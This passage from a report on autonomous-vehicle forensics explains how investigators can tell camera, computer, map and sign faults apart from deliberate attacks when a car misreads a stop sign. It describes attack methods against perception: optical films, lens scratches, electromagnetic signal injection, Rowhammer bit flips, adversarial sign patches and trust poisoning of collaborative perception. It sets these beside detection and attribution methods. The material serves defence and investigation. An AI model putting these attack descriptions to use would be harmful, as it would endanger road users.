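The abstract describes no test with traffic signs, but the film would probably affect a mismatch report the same way as a knock that puts the camera out of calibration. A sign 40 metres ahead would appear almost 15 metres too far to one side. Signs near one edge of the picture would disappear from view, and the car would file no report about them.

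A knock changes the camera's angle in its bracket, but film placed in front of the camera does not. The error caused by a knock also lasts until a workshop corrects it, so if the error disappears overnight without a repair or recalibration, somebody may have peeled the film off. Calipari and colleagues propose detecting the film by its optical side effects and by checking whether the scene makes sense. A stop sign that seems to stand in the middle of a field would fail the second check.

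He and colleagues studied a subtler attack, in which someone makes a small scratch on the camera lens or its cover. The picture looks normal in ordinary light, but when a small, bright light such as a headlamp shines through the scratch, it leaves a streak in the picture. The team designed its scratches so that the streak misled software that estimates distances from a single camera.

In tests on recorded street scenes, the software placed other vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Experiments with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced large errors. The team did not test traffic signs. If a streak distorted distances to signs as much, one 40 metres away could seem 54 metres away, and the car might compare it with the wrong record.

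This attack weakens a useful rule for telling camera damage from sign damage, which is that a crack on the camera normally stays in the same place in the picture. The streak depends on both the scratch and the lamp, so it moves when the lamp moves. If the lamp belongs to the vehicle whose distance the software is estimating, the streak follows that vehicle from frame to frame, and an investigator could easily mistake it for something in the scene. The damage would not show in frames without a bright light or in a test picture taken in the even lighting of a workshop.

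Finding the scratch doesn't make its cause clear. Gravel, a dirty cloth and an attacker can all scratch a lens, and the physics of the resulting streak is the same in each case. An attacker chooses the scratch's shape for its effect, but an accidental scratch that causes a misreading also has a harmful shape. As with the leaf, investigators see only the scratches that caused trouble.

### In the sensor's electronics

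Cables and circuit tracks can act as antennas. If an attacker transmits a suitable radio signal close to a camera, the wiring picks it up and the signal mixes with the image data. The attacker doesn't need a clear view of the camera, because radio waves pass through many materials.

One common result is a picture with noisy dots. Another is coloured stripes, often purple, which appear when whole rows of picture data get lost on the way to the processor. The processor then combines the wrong neighbouring pixels when it reconstructs the colours.

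*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third pattern, in which semi-transparent red, green and blue bands lie across the picture. No rows were missing, so the signal had probably affected the pixels before the sensor turned their charges into numbers. A checksum calculated after that step would match the corrupted picture and so would not detect the attack.

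The team photographed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with and without interference, and ran six object detectors on the photos. With interference, the four detectors from the YOLO family found far fewer of the people, vehicles and traffic lights. One of them found 72% without interference and 51% with it. The other two detectors were less affected, and one dropped only from 74.2% to 73.5%. The experiment shows that the bands can hide objects from detectors, but it did not include sign classification, so it does not show that they can make a system misread "Stop" as "No Parking".

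These pictures look much like those from a failing sensor or image processor. The interference stops when the attacker switches off the transmitter, so the camera will pass a self-test a minute later. A loose cable that loses contact only on bumps can produce the same result.

Electromagnetic interference may also leave a trace in the image sensor's covered pixels. Many sensors have some pixels under a light-proof cover, which measure background noise so that the processor can subtract it. Interference can brighten these pixels even though light from the scene cannot reach them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, measured this effect in four sensor models. Most sensors do not give users access to the covered pixels, so the team covered ordinary pixels with opaque material instead.

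The highest value in a frame averaged about 51 without interference and about 680 with it. Temperatures from 14 to 50 °C had little effect on the undisturbed values. The team could use the spread of the values to detect disturbed frames on its main sensor, missing about 2.7% of them and wrongly flagging about 2.7% of undisturbed frames. At 30 frames a second, that would still mean a false alarm almost every second, so a car would need to use a stricter threshold or require several suspicious frames in a row.

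In a mismatch case, bright values in the covered pixels would be strong evidence that the problem was electrical rather than caused by the sign, the weather or the lens. They would not show that anybody was transmitting, because the team compared disturbed sensors with healthy ones, and a damaged cable or an unsteady power supply might also upset the covered pixels. A car would have to save these values with the raw image, because the finished picture omits them.

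The attack's short range makes it less plausible in many cases. In the 2025 experiment, the antenna was about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable. In the 2026 experiment, both the stripes and the trace in the covered pixels had disappeared at 20 centimetres. Stronger equipment might reach further, but on this evidence, if a moving car's camera shows coloured stripes for two seconds at one junction, a bad connection is a much better first guess than a roadside transmitter.

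### In the computer's memory

An attack on memory can cause a real hardware error. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even though the program never writes to them. The flipped bits reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%.

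The experiment concerned graphics processors in general, and a car's computer may use a different type of memory or have better protection. An attacker would also have to get a program running on the car's computer. An accuracy loss on that scale would be hard to miss, because the car would misread signs all along the road. To make the car misread only stop signs, the attacker would need much finer control over which bits flip.

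If such an attack succeeded, the camera's picture would be normal and the sign would be clean. A technician who copied the memory would find a wrong weight and could correctly call it a hardware error, but couldn't tell from the flipped bit whether a cosmic ray, a worn chip or a hostile program had caused it. Finding the flip in one of the few weights that matter isn't strong evidence of an attack, because flips in unimportant weights rarely cause misreadings and an investigator would hardly ever see them.

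The pattern of errors is more informative than any single error. A burst of errors in neighbouring memory rows within a few seconds is unlikely to come from one cosmic ray, but it could come from a failing chip. If the same weight is corrupted again each time the software reloads it, the memory cell may be defective, or a program causing the errors may still be running. The log from error-correcting memory can show these patterns if it records the address and time of each error.

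The best evidence of an attack would be the attacker's program. If a technician replaces the computer and discards the old one, that evidence may be lost. A restart alone may leave the program in place. If the program has already deleted itself, investigators may be unable to tell the remaining error from an accidental one.

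## Which checks show where the error entered?

When one trace fits several causes, an investigator can still find where the error entered by changing one part of the chain at a time. Processing the saved image on another computer tests the computer, and viewing the same sign through another camera tests the camera. The result of each comparison depends on what the two setups have in common.

### Why two sources are not enough

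A sign mismatch is one failed comparison, so it cannot show which side is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, explain how many sources such a diagnosis needs. If investigators compare n sources in pairs, they can be certain of identifying up to k faulty ones only if

k ≤ (n − 1)/2

With only a camera and a map, the comparison cannot identify which source is faulty. A third source, such as another car, makes it possible to identify one faulty source. Identifying two takes at least five sources.

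The guarantee also fails if a comparison can come out normal when one of its two sources is wrong. Sources can share a fault, so ten cars with the same network count as one source if the network is the problem.

Antonante and colleagues tested several diagnostic methods on Baidu's driving software in a simulator, using obstacles instead of signs. The best method overall was about 96.7% accurate at judging whether an output was wrong, but only 83.0% accurate at judging whether a component had failed. A simple rule that always attributed the error to the source ranked less reliable did slightly better on components, at 85.6%. The designers had ranked the camera last, so if the same rule were applied to signs, it would attribute every error caused by an outdated map to the camera.

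### Run the saved image again

The replay test is a good place to start because it needs no trip to the junction, and because the evidence in the car's computer may not survive a restart. Engineers take the processed image that the network received and run it through the same network version on a computer known to work. If possible, they also run it on the original computer before anybody restarts or updates it. In the "No Parking" example, there are four possible results:

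| Computer known to work | Original computer | Where the error probably entered |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | "No Parking" | The original computer, through a permanent fault or altered data in its memory |
| "Stop" | "Stop" | The original computer or its data path, through a fault that has since gone |
| "No Parking" | "No Parking" | The image, the network or the reference record |
| "No Parking" | "Stop" | Unclear, because the two computers probably run different software or settings |

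A different answer is evidence of a computer fault only if the replay repeats what the car did. If the car combined three frames and the engineers replay only one, they may get "Stop" even though the computer worked correctly. The same can happen if the car had stored "No Parking" from an earlier frame. *Pylot* (2021) describes one way to avoid this problem. Its research platform for self-driving software can log the sensor data and the outputs of its internal modules, then repeat a simulated drive so that every module receives the same inputs in the same order. Engineers can use such logs to look for the earliest module whose output differs between the drive and the replay.

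Small numerical differences are less of a worry. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that a repeated run of an object detector matched the first bit for bit, and that changing the precision of the multiplications moved the study's final measurements by at most about seven millionths. A difference that small could decide a near tie between two sign types, but it could not plausibly turn 98% for "No Parking" into a clear "Stop". Engineers should still use the car's original settings, since a different chip or a more aggressive conversion to short integers could have a larger effect.

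The replay result also depends on where along the data path the car saves the image. If the car saves it before a bad cable corrupts the data, the replay gives "Stop" and correctly indicates a fault in the data path. If the car saves it after the corruption, the replay gives "No Parking", which appears to clear both the computer and the cable. Processing the raw image again and comparing the result with the saved image can reveal faults that arose between the two.

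These checks are possible only if the car kept the data. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) proposes logging every classification with the data needed to review it, but acknowledges that this may not always be practical. An American field trial of connected vehicles provides a large-scale precedent. Researchers continuously recorded sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added notes on lighting, weather and road layout.

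### When the wrong answer returns

If a working computer also reads "No Parking", somebody should look at the image. If it clearly shows a "No Parking" sign, the network was right, and the record is out of date or the car looked up the wrong one. If it shows a damaged or blurred stop sign, the next step is to check whether the sign or the camera is damaged. If it shows a clean, sharp stop sign, the network probably made the error, although a pattern that people hardly notice may have helped to mislead it.

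Running the image through a different network is a quick way to test the last possibility. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a road test in which a car approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign was designed to fool one object detector. At 25 and 20 metres the detector missed it, but another network on the same car, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it, so the camera had delivered a usable picture.

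More than one network can misread an attacked sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment with two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary networks each classified the sign from four distances, between 76 centimetres and about 4.6 metres, and were right in 6 of the 16 cases. One attacked sign can therefore produce a mixture of right and wrong answers that looks like random error. The test distances were far shorter than those at which a moving car has to read a sign.

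If another network reads the same image as "Stop", the original network has a weakness, but that weakness could have caused an ordinary error or let an attack succeed. Engineers can narrow this down by editing the image. If they digitally remove a sticker and the reading changes to "Stop", the sticker contributed to the error, but the test doesn't show why somebody put it there.

Investigators can also add a suspected fault to a clean image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a toolkit that simulates camera faults such as a broken lens, deposits on the protective window, lens distortion and missing data. The toolkit can combine faults, such as a broken lens with condensation, and records the settings and random seeds so that others can recreate every damaged frame. An investigator could take another car's clear picture of the stop sign and add a crack like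 the one on the suspect camera. If the network then classifies the sign as "No Parking", the crack is enough to explain the error. If the network still recognizes the stop sign under many similar cracks, the investigator should look for another cause.

### Test the camera with other views

Many cars have several cameras with overlapping views, so the investigator may have another picture of the sign from the same moment. If the same network reads "Stop" in that picture, the original camera may be at fault. But the pictures can differ even when both cameras work properly, because a long-range camera shows a distant sign larger than a mid-range one does, or because a raindrop covers only one lens.

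Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a mid-range and a long-range camera with voting across frames and three other defences. The combination lowered the success rate of attacks on sign and traffic light recognition from 37.4% to 18.2%. This is a useful gain in safety, but it doesn't show how much the extra camera contributed. *AD²* (2026) uses a trained classifier to look for contradictions between three overlapping cameras and between successive moments. A contradiction shows that something is wrong with the images, but an attack is only one possible cause.

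Agreement between cameras is also weaker evidence than it seems. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Abrar and Hariri, 2023) points out that duplicate sensors may help against random disturbances but not against an attacker who knows that type of sensor. A lamp that dazzles one forward-facing camera will probably dazzle the one next to it.

Later frames help separate brief disturbances from lasting ones. In the fault injections by Jha and colleagues, only 2% of the misclassifications lasted more than one frame. So if a car reads "No Parking" in ten frames in a row, the cause is unlikely to be a momentary calculation error, but it could be a corrupted weight or a patch on the sign. A reading that changes as the car gets closer suggests a problem of distance or angle.

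The car's readings of other signs extend the same comparison over minutes or days, but this requires deciding how many errors are too many. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) sets a limit by allowing each sensor a certain number of faulty readings within a fixed window. On the robot vehicle used in the study, one wheel sensor was allowed 11 faulty readings in 50 and the GPS receiver 9. So if the two contradicted each other more than 20 times in 50 readings, transient faults could not explain it, and at least one sensor had a lasting problem.

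The team added simulated attacks to recorded speed data from the robot. With the 50-reading window, which lasted five seconds, the rule raised no false alarms. It raised the alarm in 100% of checks when an attacker added a constant error and in 93.3% when the error was random. It never detected an attack designed to stay hidden. With a 10-reading window, the detection rate for random errors fell to 36.1%.

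A manufacturer could set a similar allowance for mismatches per 50 signs. Exceeding it would justify inspecting the car but not accusing anyone of an attack, because Park and colleagues deliberately treat permanent faults and attacks as the same thing.

### Compare cars and signs in one table

The investigator can test the same sign with another car that has a different camera and computer. If that car's reading also differs from the record, the sign and the record are the most likely sources of the error. If its reading matches the record, the investigator has a reason to re-examine the original car.

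Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, measured how much data from the car ahead helps detect sensor errors. They used a real car's recorded speed, simulated a car following it, and added errors to the follower's speed and position readings. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad reading as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For the subtlest errors, using the leading car's data raised the AUC from 0.729 to 0.923, and a better detection method raised it further to 0.936. A 1.5-second delay in the data lowered the AUC from 0.936 to 0.894.

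The method could fail if an attacker altered both cars' data so that they remained consistent with each other. It also relies on a physical link between the cars' movements, since a follower has to brake when the leader does. Two cars that read the same sign have no such link, but their readings should at least match.

With several cars and several signs, the pattern of mismatches is often more informative than any single one. In this invented example, each car passes five signs several times:

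| Car and software | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 | Sign 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, version 7 | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Car B, version 7 | Match | Mismatch | Match | Match | Match |
| Car C, version 7 | Match | Mismatch | Match | Match | One mismatch, then matches |
| Car D, version 8 | Match | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Car E, version 8 | Match | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch | Match |

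The table contains four patterns:

| Pattern | Causes it favours | Causes it leaves open | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A errs everywhere | A component fault in car A | Tampering with car A, an old map copy, a positioning error | Replay its images, then inspect its camera |
| Every car errs at sign 2 | A wrong record, a worn sign | A patch that fools both versions, a model error they share | Send somebody to look at the sign |
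| Only version 8 errs at sign 4 | A model error in version 8 | A patch that fools only version 8, hardware found only in those cars | Run the same images through both versions |
| Car C errs once at sign 5 | A transient fault, glare, a passing lorry | A short attack, a wrong position on that pass | Examine the saved frames and replay them |

Car C's mismatch is the hardest to explain, because later passes cannot recreate the original conditions. If the car saved no image, the investigation may have to stop there.

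A few correct readings can't rule out an occasional model error. If version 8 misread sign 1 on 10% of passes, there would still be about a 35% chance of it reading the sign correctly on all 10 of 10 passes, and about a 4% chance on all 30 of 30. An investigator should therefore count correct readings as well as mismatches, which means asking for data from cars that filed no report.

### What can imitate these patterns

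Car A's row would look the same if somebody had stuck a light-bending film over its camera. Moving the camera to another car could show whether a defect is in the camera or the computer, but it would not reveal a film on the windscreen, because the film would stay behind. The mechanic should photograph the lens and the glass in front of it before removing anything.

A hardware fault can also look like a software fault. The manufacturer may have fitted a new camera at the same time as it introduced version 8, and a batch of those cameras may reproduce red poorly. If every car with version 8 also has the new camera, the table can't show which of the two is responsible. An older car that has the previous camera but was updated to version 8 would help separate them. If it reads sign 4 correctly, the new camera becomes the more likely cause.

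If no such car exists, engineers can test the missing combinations by replaying images from the old camera through version 8 and images from the new camera through version 7. If version 8 misreads images from both cameras, the likely cause is a model error. If both versions misread only the new camera's images, the camera is the more likely cause. The error may also occur only when version 8 is used with the new camera, because neither change is enough to cause it alone.

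Sunlight can produce errors that match the pattern in almost any row or column. A low sun behind sign 2 could cause every car that passes within the same 20 minutes to misread it. A commuter's car that always heads west at sunset might record mismatches at many signs and appear to have a faulty camera, while a car that takes that road once might produce a single unexplained error. Joshi and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell by 35% when glare saturated more than a quarter of a sign's area.

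A fair comparison uses cars that passed in the same direction, at a similar time and in similar weather. Repeating the drive at the same time on the next clear day is a simple test for glare, because the sun will be in nearly the same place. If the misreading returns at sunset but not at noon, glare is a strong candidate. An attacker's lamp could also come on at sunset, so the camera frames still need checking.

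### Can software separate errors from attacks?

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of pattern recognition for networks of small wireless sensors. *An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Basile, Gupta and colleagues, 2006) uses hidden Markov models, which describe how a process moves between unobserved states and how those states produce the observed readings. The method models how the environment behaves without errors and how the bad data behave, then uses the structure of the models to identify the type of error or attack. The researchers demonstrated it on a month of sensor data from Great Duck Island.

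*A Machine Learning Approach for Identifying and Classifying Faults* (Warriach, Aiello and Tei, 2012) applies a similar method to faults alone. In each time window, the software groups similar readings into states and treats the state with the most readings as the true one. It then learns which state a faulty sensor reports for each true state. A sensor with a constant offset shifts every state in the same direction. A stuck sensor reports the same value for every true state. For example, temperature sensors in one laboratory kept reporting 122 °C when their batteries ran low.

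A manufacturer could build the same kind of table for a car, with the true sign types in the rows and the car's readings in the columns. A computer stuck on one answer would fill a single column. Poor focus would probably spread errors among signs that look alike. If the car read stop signs as "No Parking" but read every other sign correctly, the pattern would suggest a model error, a stuck circuit that affects few calculations, or an attack on that one type of sign.

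The last case shows that this approach can tell an attack from a fault only if the two leave different patterns. An attacker who makes a sensor repeat one value produces the same table as a flat battery. The approach is also harder to apply to cars than to fixed sensors, which can measure the same surroundings for weeks, because a car sees a sign for a few seconds and may never return.

### When the reports themselves are false

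The comparison between cars has so far assumed honest reports. An attacker who controls some of the cars, or can create convincing fake ones, could make a correct reading look like a mismatch or a false reading look confirmed. If three cars honestly report "Stop" and four fake ones report "No Parking", a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Coordinated false reports could also lead a map service to change a correct record, or lead to a road crew being sent to an undamaged sign.

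Most research on this problem concerns collaborative perception, in which connected vehicles share what their sensors detect. A common defence is to give each sender a trust score that rises when others confirm its reports and falls when they contradict it. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a single overall score by lying about one object and telling the truth about everything else.

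A simplified version of their calculation defines trust as

(confirmed reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

Suppose other cars confirm 99 of a car's reports about various signs and contradict all 10 of its reports about one stop sign. The car's overall trust score is 100/111, or about 90%, but a separate score for the stop sign is 1/12, or about 8%. Liu and colleagues' method keeps separate scores for objects with persistent contradictions and uses the lowest one to limit the car's overall trust. In simulated traffic, this raised the AUC by as much as 0.427 compared with an earlier method that pooled the evidence.

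The method separates honest errors from attacks partly by distance and duration. In the team's data, most honest errors concerned objects more than 50 metres away and lasted only briefly, whereas an attacker has a reason to keep up a lie about something nearby. This works well against noise, but it can't distinguish an attack from a lasting fault, such as a cracked lens or an outdated map copy, that can cause a car to make the same mistake about a nearby sign every day.

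An attacker can also turn such defences against a car that is working properly. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), the same team designed objects that lidar detects from some directions but not from others. A car whose lidar misses the object reports no object there, other cars report one, and the defence lowers its trust in the first car. In the team's tests, defences flagged or suppressed the targeted car in up to 87.76% of scenarios. A countermeasure that leaves out areas where a car's own perception is uncertain reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%.

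These experiments used lidar and solid objects, but a sign can also look different from different lanes. A twisted sign or a patch of glare might cause one car's reading to differ from those of ten others, even if that car is working properly and reporting what it detected. An investigator should therefore compare the cars' positions before deciding that the outlier is faulty or sending false reports.

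*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) argues that checks on the whole scene miss small, deliberate changes to an object's position, and proposes closer checks on the objects that matter most for safety. For signs, a shift of a few metres could bring up the wrong record.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) addresses the case in which no vehicle is trusted at the start. Its method combines data from different groups of cars and compares each result with an earlier normal one. It clears any car that has contributed to a normal result and treats the rest as suspects. This works if a malicious car makes the result abnormal for every group it joins. A car that sends false data about only one sign could be cleared by normal results at the others.

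These systems have to decide while the cars are moving, based on the reports that arrive, but someone investigating a sign mismatch can choose which cars to collect evidence from. If 60 cars passed the stop sign that day and four reported "No Parking", images from a random sample of the other 56 would quickly show whether those four are typical. Images are harder to fake consistently than a sign type and a confidence score, though an attacker with enough effort could fake them too.

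Connected vehicles also have a formal procedure for dealing with bad senders, called misbehaviour reporting. Vehicles sign their messages with digital certificates, which let a receiver check that a message came from a registered sender and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true. *A Framework for Identifying Compromised Nodes in Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Yu and Ning, 2005) explains that an attacker who obtains a sensor's secret key can impersonate it completely, and that most methods of the time could detect or tolerate false data without showing who had introduced it.

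A vehicle that receives an implausible message can forward it as evidence to a central authority, which compares reports from many vehicles. The authority should give a single accusation little weight, since the accuser may be the faulty or malicious party. Vehicles change certificates regularly to protect their owners' privacy, so the authority also has to check whether several accusations came from the same vehicle. If the evidence is strong enough, the authority can revoke the original sender's certificates, and other vehicles will then ignore that sender's messages.

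The authority can revoke a vehicle's certificates before finding out whether the sender has a broken camera or a hostile operator, because revocation protects other road users in both cases. It does have to find out before readmitting the vehicle. Replacing a broken camera solves the problem, but if somebody has stolen the vehicle's cryptographic keys, the false messages will start again as soon as the vehicle has new certificates, unless a technician also closes the security gap.

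## How far can data show that an error was deliberate?

A test can show that stickers on a sign caused a car to misread it, but not whether the person who put them there meant to fool cars. Such evidence makes an attack more or less probable, but the final probability also depends partly on how common attacks are. An investigator therefore needs a rough estimate of how often each possible cause occurs.

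### How common is each cause?

Telling faults from manipulation would ideally start with a large set of past sign mismatches, each with a confirmed cause. But most manufacturers keep their test data private, and *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023) found that reliable failure figures are scarce even for individual parts. One earlier risk analysis took its radar figure from a 1954 publication and its camera and lidar figures from a source that described its own values as arbitrary.

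Richter and colleagues turned to public reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2020 and November 2021. These list disengagements, which are occasions when the car or its test driver switched off the self-driving system. The team assumed that disengagements rise and fall with failures, and converted them into hourly rates:

| Reported cause | Disengagements | Per 100,000 hours of driving |
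|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 708 | 215 |
| Hardware issue | 53 | 16 |
| Camera | 6 | 1.8 |
| Sensor failure | 1 | 0.3 |
| Map | 1 | 0.3 |

These rates are a poor guide to sign mismatches. Object detection covers much more than signs, and a wrong map record that did no harm would not appear, because nobody would have switched the system off. The map rate is based on a single event, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The full table has no category for attacks. Its "Vehicle Platform Manipulation" category, with 352 disengagements, covers ordinary trouble with parts such as actuators, gears and software.

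Sign damage is better documented. *Field Investigation of Highway Sign Damage Rates and Inspector Accuracy*, by Immaneni, Rasdorf and colleagues, draws on night rides that researchers took with North Carolina's sign inspectors in early 2005. It estimates that 2.37% of signs a year were damaged badly enough to need replacement. People caused the damage to 1.3% of signs, nature caused it to 0.9%, and both contributed to it on 0.17%. Paintballs had hit about 66% of the vandalised signs, bullets 26% and eggs 8%.

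The rate depends heavily on the place and on what counts as damage. It ranged from zero to 5.66% across the five North Carolina districts. *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (Iowa State University's Institute for Transportation, 2019) reports that people vandalise one in ten Iowa signs each year, but that figure includes theft and bent posts. Age can matter more than vandalism. Of 476 signs due for replacement in north-west Wyoming, 77% were peeling, faded or at the end of their usable lives (*People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”*, Cowboy State Daily, 2024).

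None of these statistics includes a rate for attacks on sign recognition. Wang and colleagues successfully attacked commercial cars in their own experiments, which shows that such attacks can work but not how often anyone tries them. North Carolina has about 970,000 state-maintained signs, and at the rates above, people ruin roughly 14,000 of them a year. If ten of those were attacks on self-driving cars, that would be fewer than one in 1,000. The real number could be zero, or it could be higher than anyone suspects, because an inspector who found an adversarial patch would probably record it as vandalism.

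### From a starting guess to a probability

Bayes' rule combines a starting guess, called a prior, with new evidence:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / P(evidence)

The last term is the sum of P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) over all possible causes. P(evidence | cause), called the likelihood, is the chance of seeing the evidence if that cause is true.

Suppose a car reports a mismatch at a stop sign, and other cars then report the same mismatch there. All the priors and likelihoods in this example are invented:

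| Cause | Prior | Chance that other cars report it too | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated map | 60% | 95% | 73.9% |
| Damaged sign | 25% | 60% | 19.5% |
| Model error | 10% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Component fault | 4.9% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Attack | 0.1% | 70% | 0.09% |

The priors give map errors a far larger share than the California figures would. That seems reasonable, because companies testing self-driving cars presumably maintain the maps of their test areas better than an ordinary car's map provider can maintain a map of a whole country.

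The probability of an attack is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007, divided by 0.771, the sum for all five causes. This gives about 0.0009, slightly below the initial 0.001. The other cars' reports practically rule out a component fault, since a broken camera in one car cannot affect the rest. They also make an attack slightly less likely, because an outdated map explains them even better.

A road crew then visits the junction. It confirms that the map is right and finds stickers on the sign.

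| Cause | Chance of this finding | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated map | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Damaged sign | 5% | 81.5% |
| Model error | 1% | 5.4% |
| Component fault | 1% | 0.05% |
| Attack | 90% | 6.8% |

The 0.1% for an outdated map allows for the chance that the crew checked the wrong sign. "Damaged sign" now mostly means a sign with ordinary stickers, which is still about 12 times as likely as an attack. The inspection has made an attack about 75 times more probable, but it is still probably not the cause.

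The result depends strongly on the prior for an attack, which is also the number with the least data behind it. In this table, the other priors shrink or grow in proportion to make room:

| Prior probability of an attack | Probability after both steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 89% |

Two investigators could therefore agree on every fact about the sign and still disagree about the cause. An attack would be more likely than not only if its prior probability were above about 1.3%. A prior that high could be justified if, say, the police had found similar stickers on three other signs that week.

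The final probability of an attack also depends on the 70% likelihood, which assumes that the other cars are susceptible to the same pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a pattern that fooled one car often had no effect on another. If the other cars are different models and the likelihood is 10%, the final probability drops to about 1%. So misreadings by many unrelated models are better evidence of a badly damaged sign than of a patch.

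An investigator could also go wrong by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Reports from ten cars that use the same network and see the same sign provide little more evidence than reports from one or two. But if all ten report the mismatch and the investigator multiplies by 70% for an attack and by 60% for a damaged sign once for each car, the odds of an attack relative to damage rise almost fivefold.

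More specific evidence can be far more persuasive. Suppose a laboratory finds that the stickers match a published attack pattern in shape and position, and that such a match has a 50% chance of occurring in an attack and a 0.1% chance under any other cause. The probability of an attack then rises from 6.8% to about 97%. Physical evidence can therefore show quite convincingly that somebody designed a pattern to fool a classifier, but it would not distinguish a saboteur from a student who had tried to repeat the experiment.

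### When experts supply the numbers

Operators of Dutch floodgates have a similar problem when a sensor reports the wrong water level. In *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) built a Bayesian network to help them. This is a diagram of linked causes and observations with a probability attached to each link. The network uses test results and eight circumstances, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance. A technical failure becomes more likely if cleaning the sensor fixes the problem, and an attack becomes more likely if a second sensor gives the same wrong level.

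The team wanted to use records of real incidents, but experts in the field reported few or no attacks, and the existing records were confidential. Ten experts therefore estimated the probabilities, with technical failure as the default explanation.

Some of the numbers are hard to believe. If all five circumstances that favour an attack are present and the three that favour a failure are absent, the network gives a 97% probability of an attack before anyone runs a test. If all eight are present, the probability is 2%. The 97% seems far too high for a sector with hardly any known attacks, since even a well-maintained sensor that strangers can reach must sometimes fail by itself. Experts can describe what an attack would look like, but they have little basis for estimating how often one happens. Chockalingam and colleagues tried the network only on two invented scenarios, which show how to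 use it but not how often it is right.

Carmakers could still use this structure. For a sign mismatch, they might list circumstances such as whether a stranger could have reached the camera and when somebody last cleaned it. Writing down the probabilities would at least let others challenge them.

### Detectors of adversarial signs

Software that recognises attacked signs could in principle supply the specific evidence that the floodgate experts lacked. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection*, present such a program, called ViLAS. It runs a second model alongside the car's sign classifier. This model has learned to match pictures of signs with written labels, and it produces its own probability for each type of sign. ViLAS then measures the disagreement between the two sets of probabilities, p and q:

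α = ½ [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)], where D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. If the classifier gives 98% for "No Parking" and 2% for "Stop", and the second model gives the reverse, α is about 3.7. If the second model gives 60% and 40%, α is about 0.66. ViLAS labels a picture adversarial if α exceeds a threshold, which the developers set using ordinary pictures.

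Mumcu and Yilmaz tested ViLAS on German traffic signs with four classifiers and four attacks. Its average AUC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For patches, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.94. ViLAS works best if its second model differs from the classifier. When both used the same type of network, the AUC for one digital attack fell to 0.13, so the attacked pictures usually looked less suspicious than the clean ones.

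The choice of test pictures is a serious problem for attribution. The clean set contained only pictures that the classifier had read correctly, and the attacked set only pictures that it had misread. A program that detected all misreadings, but could not tell attacks from ordinary errors, could have scored perfectly. The classifiers were between 97% and 99% accurate on 12,630 pictures, so each made roughly 130 to 380 ordinary errors, and the test left all of these out. It also had no separate groups for naturally damaged signs or pictures from faulty cameras.

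One of the four attacks imitated daylight or street lamps shining on a sign. ViLAS detected it well, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, but real daylight could presumably produce the same picture and alarm without an attacker.

ViLAS can still be useful to a car, because a large disagreement between two models is a good reason to distrust a reading, whatever the cause. But an alarm is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attacks trigger it more often than innocent misreadings do. If the program flags 90% of attacks and 5% of innocent misreadings, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from a prior of 0.1% to about 1.8%. If it flags 90% of both, the probability stays at 0.1%.

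Researchers could measure that difference with existing material. Atif and colleagues' simulated camera failures would provide misread pictures, and road agencies have plenty of damaged signs to photograph. The detector would have to rank attacked pictures above both of these, not just above pictures the car read correctly.

### Measuring the distance to a fault

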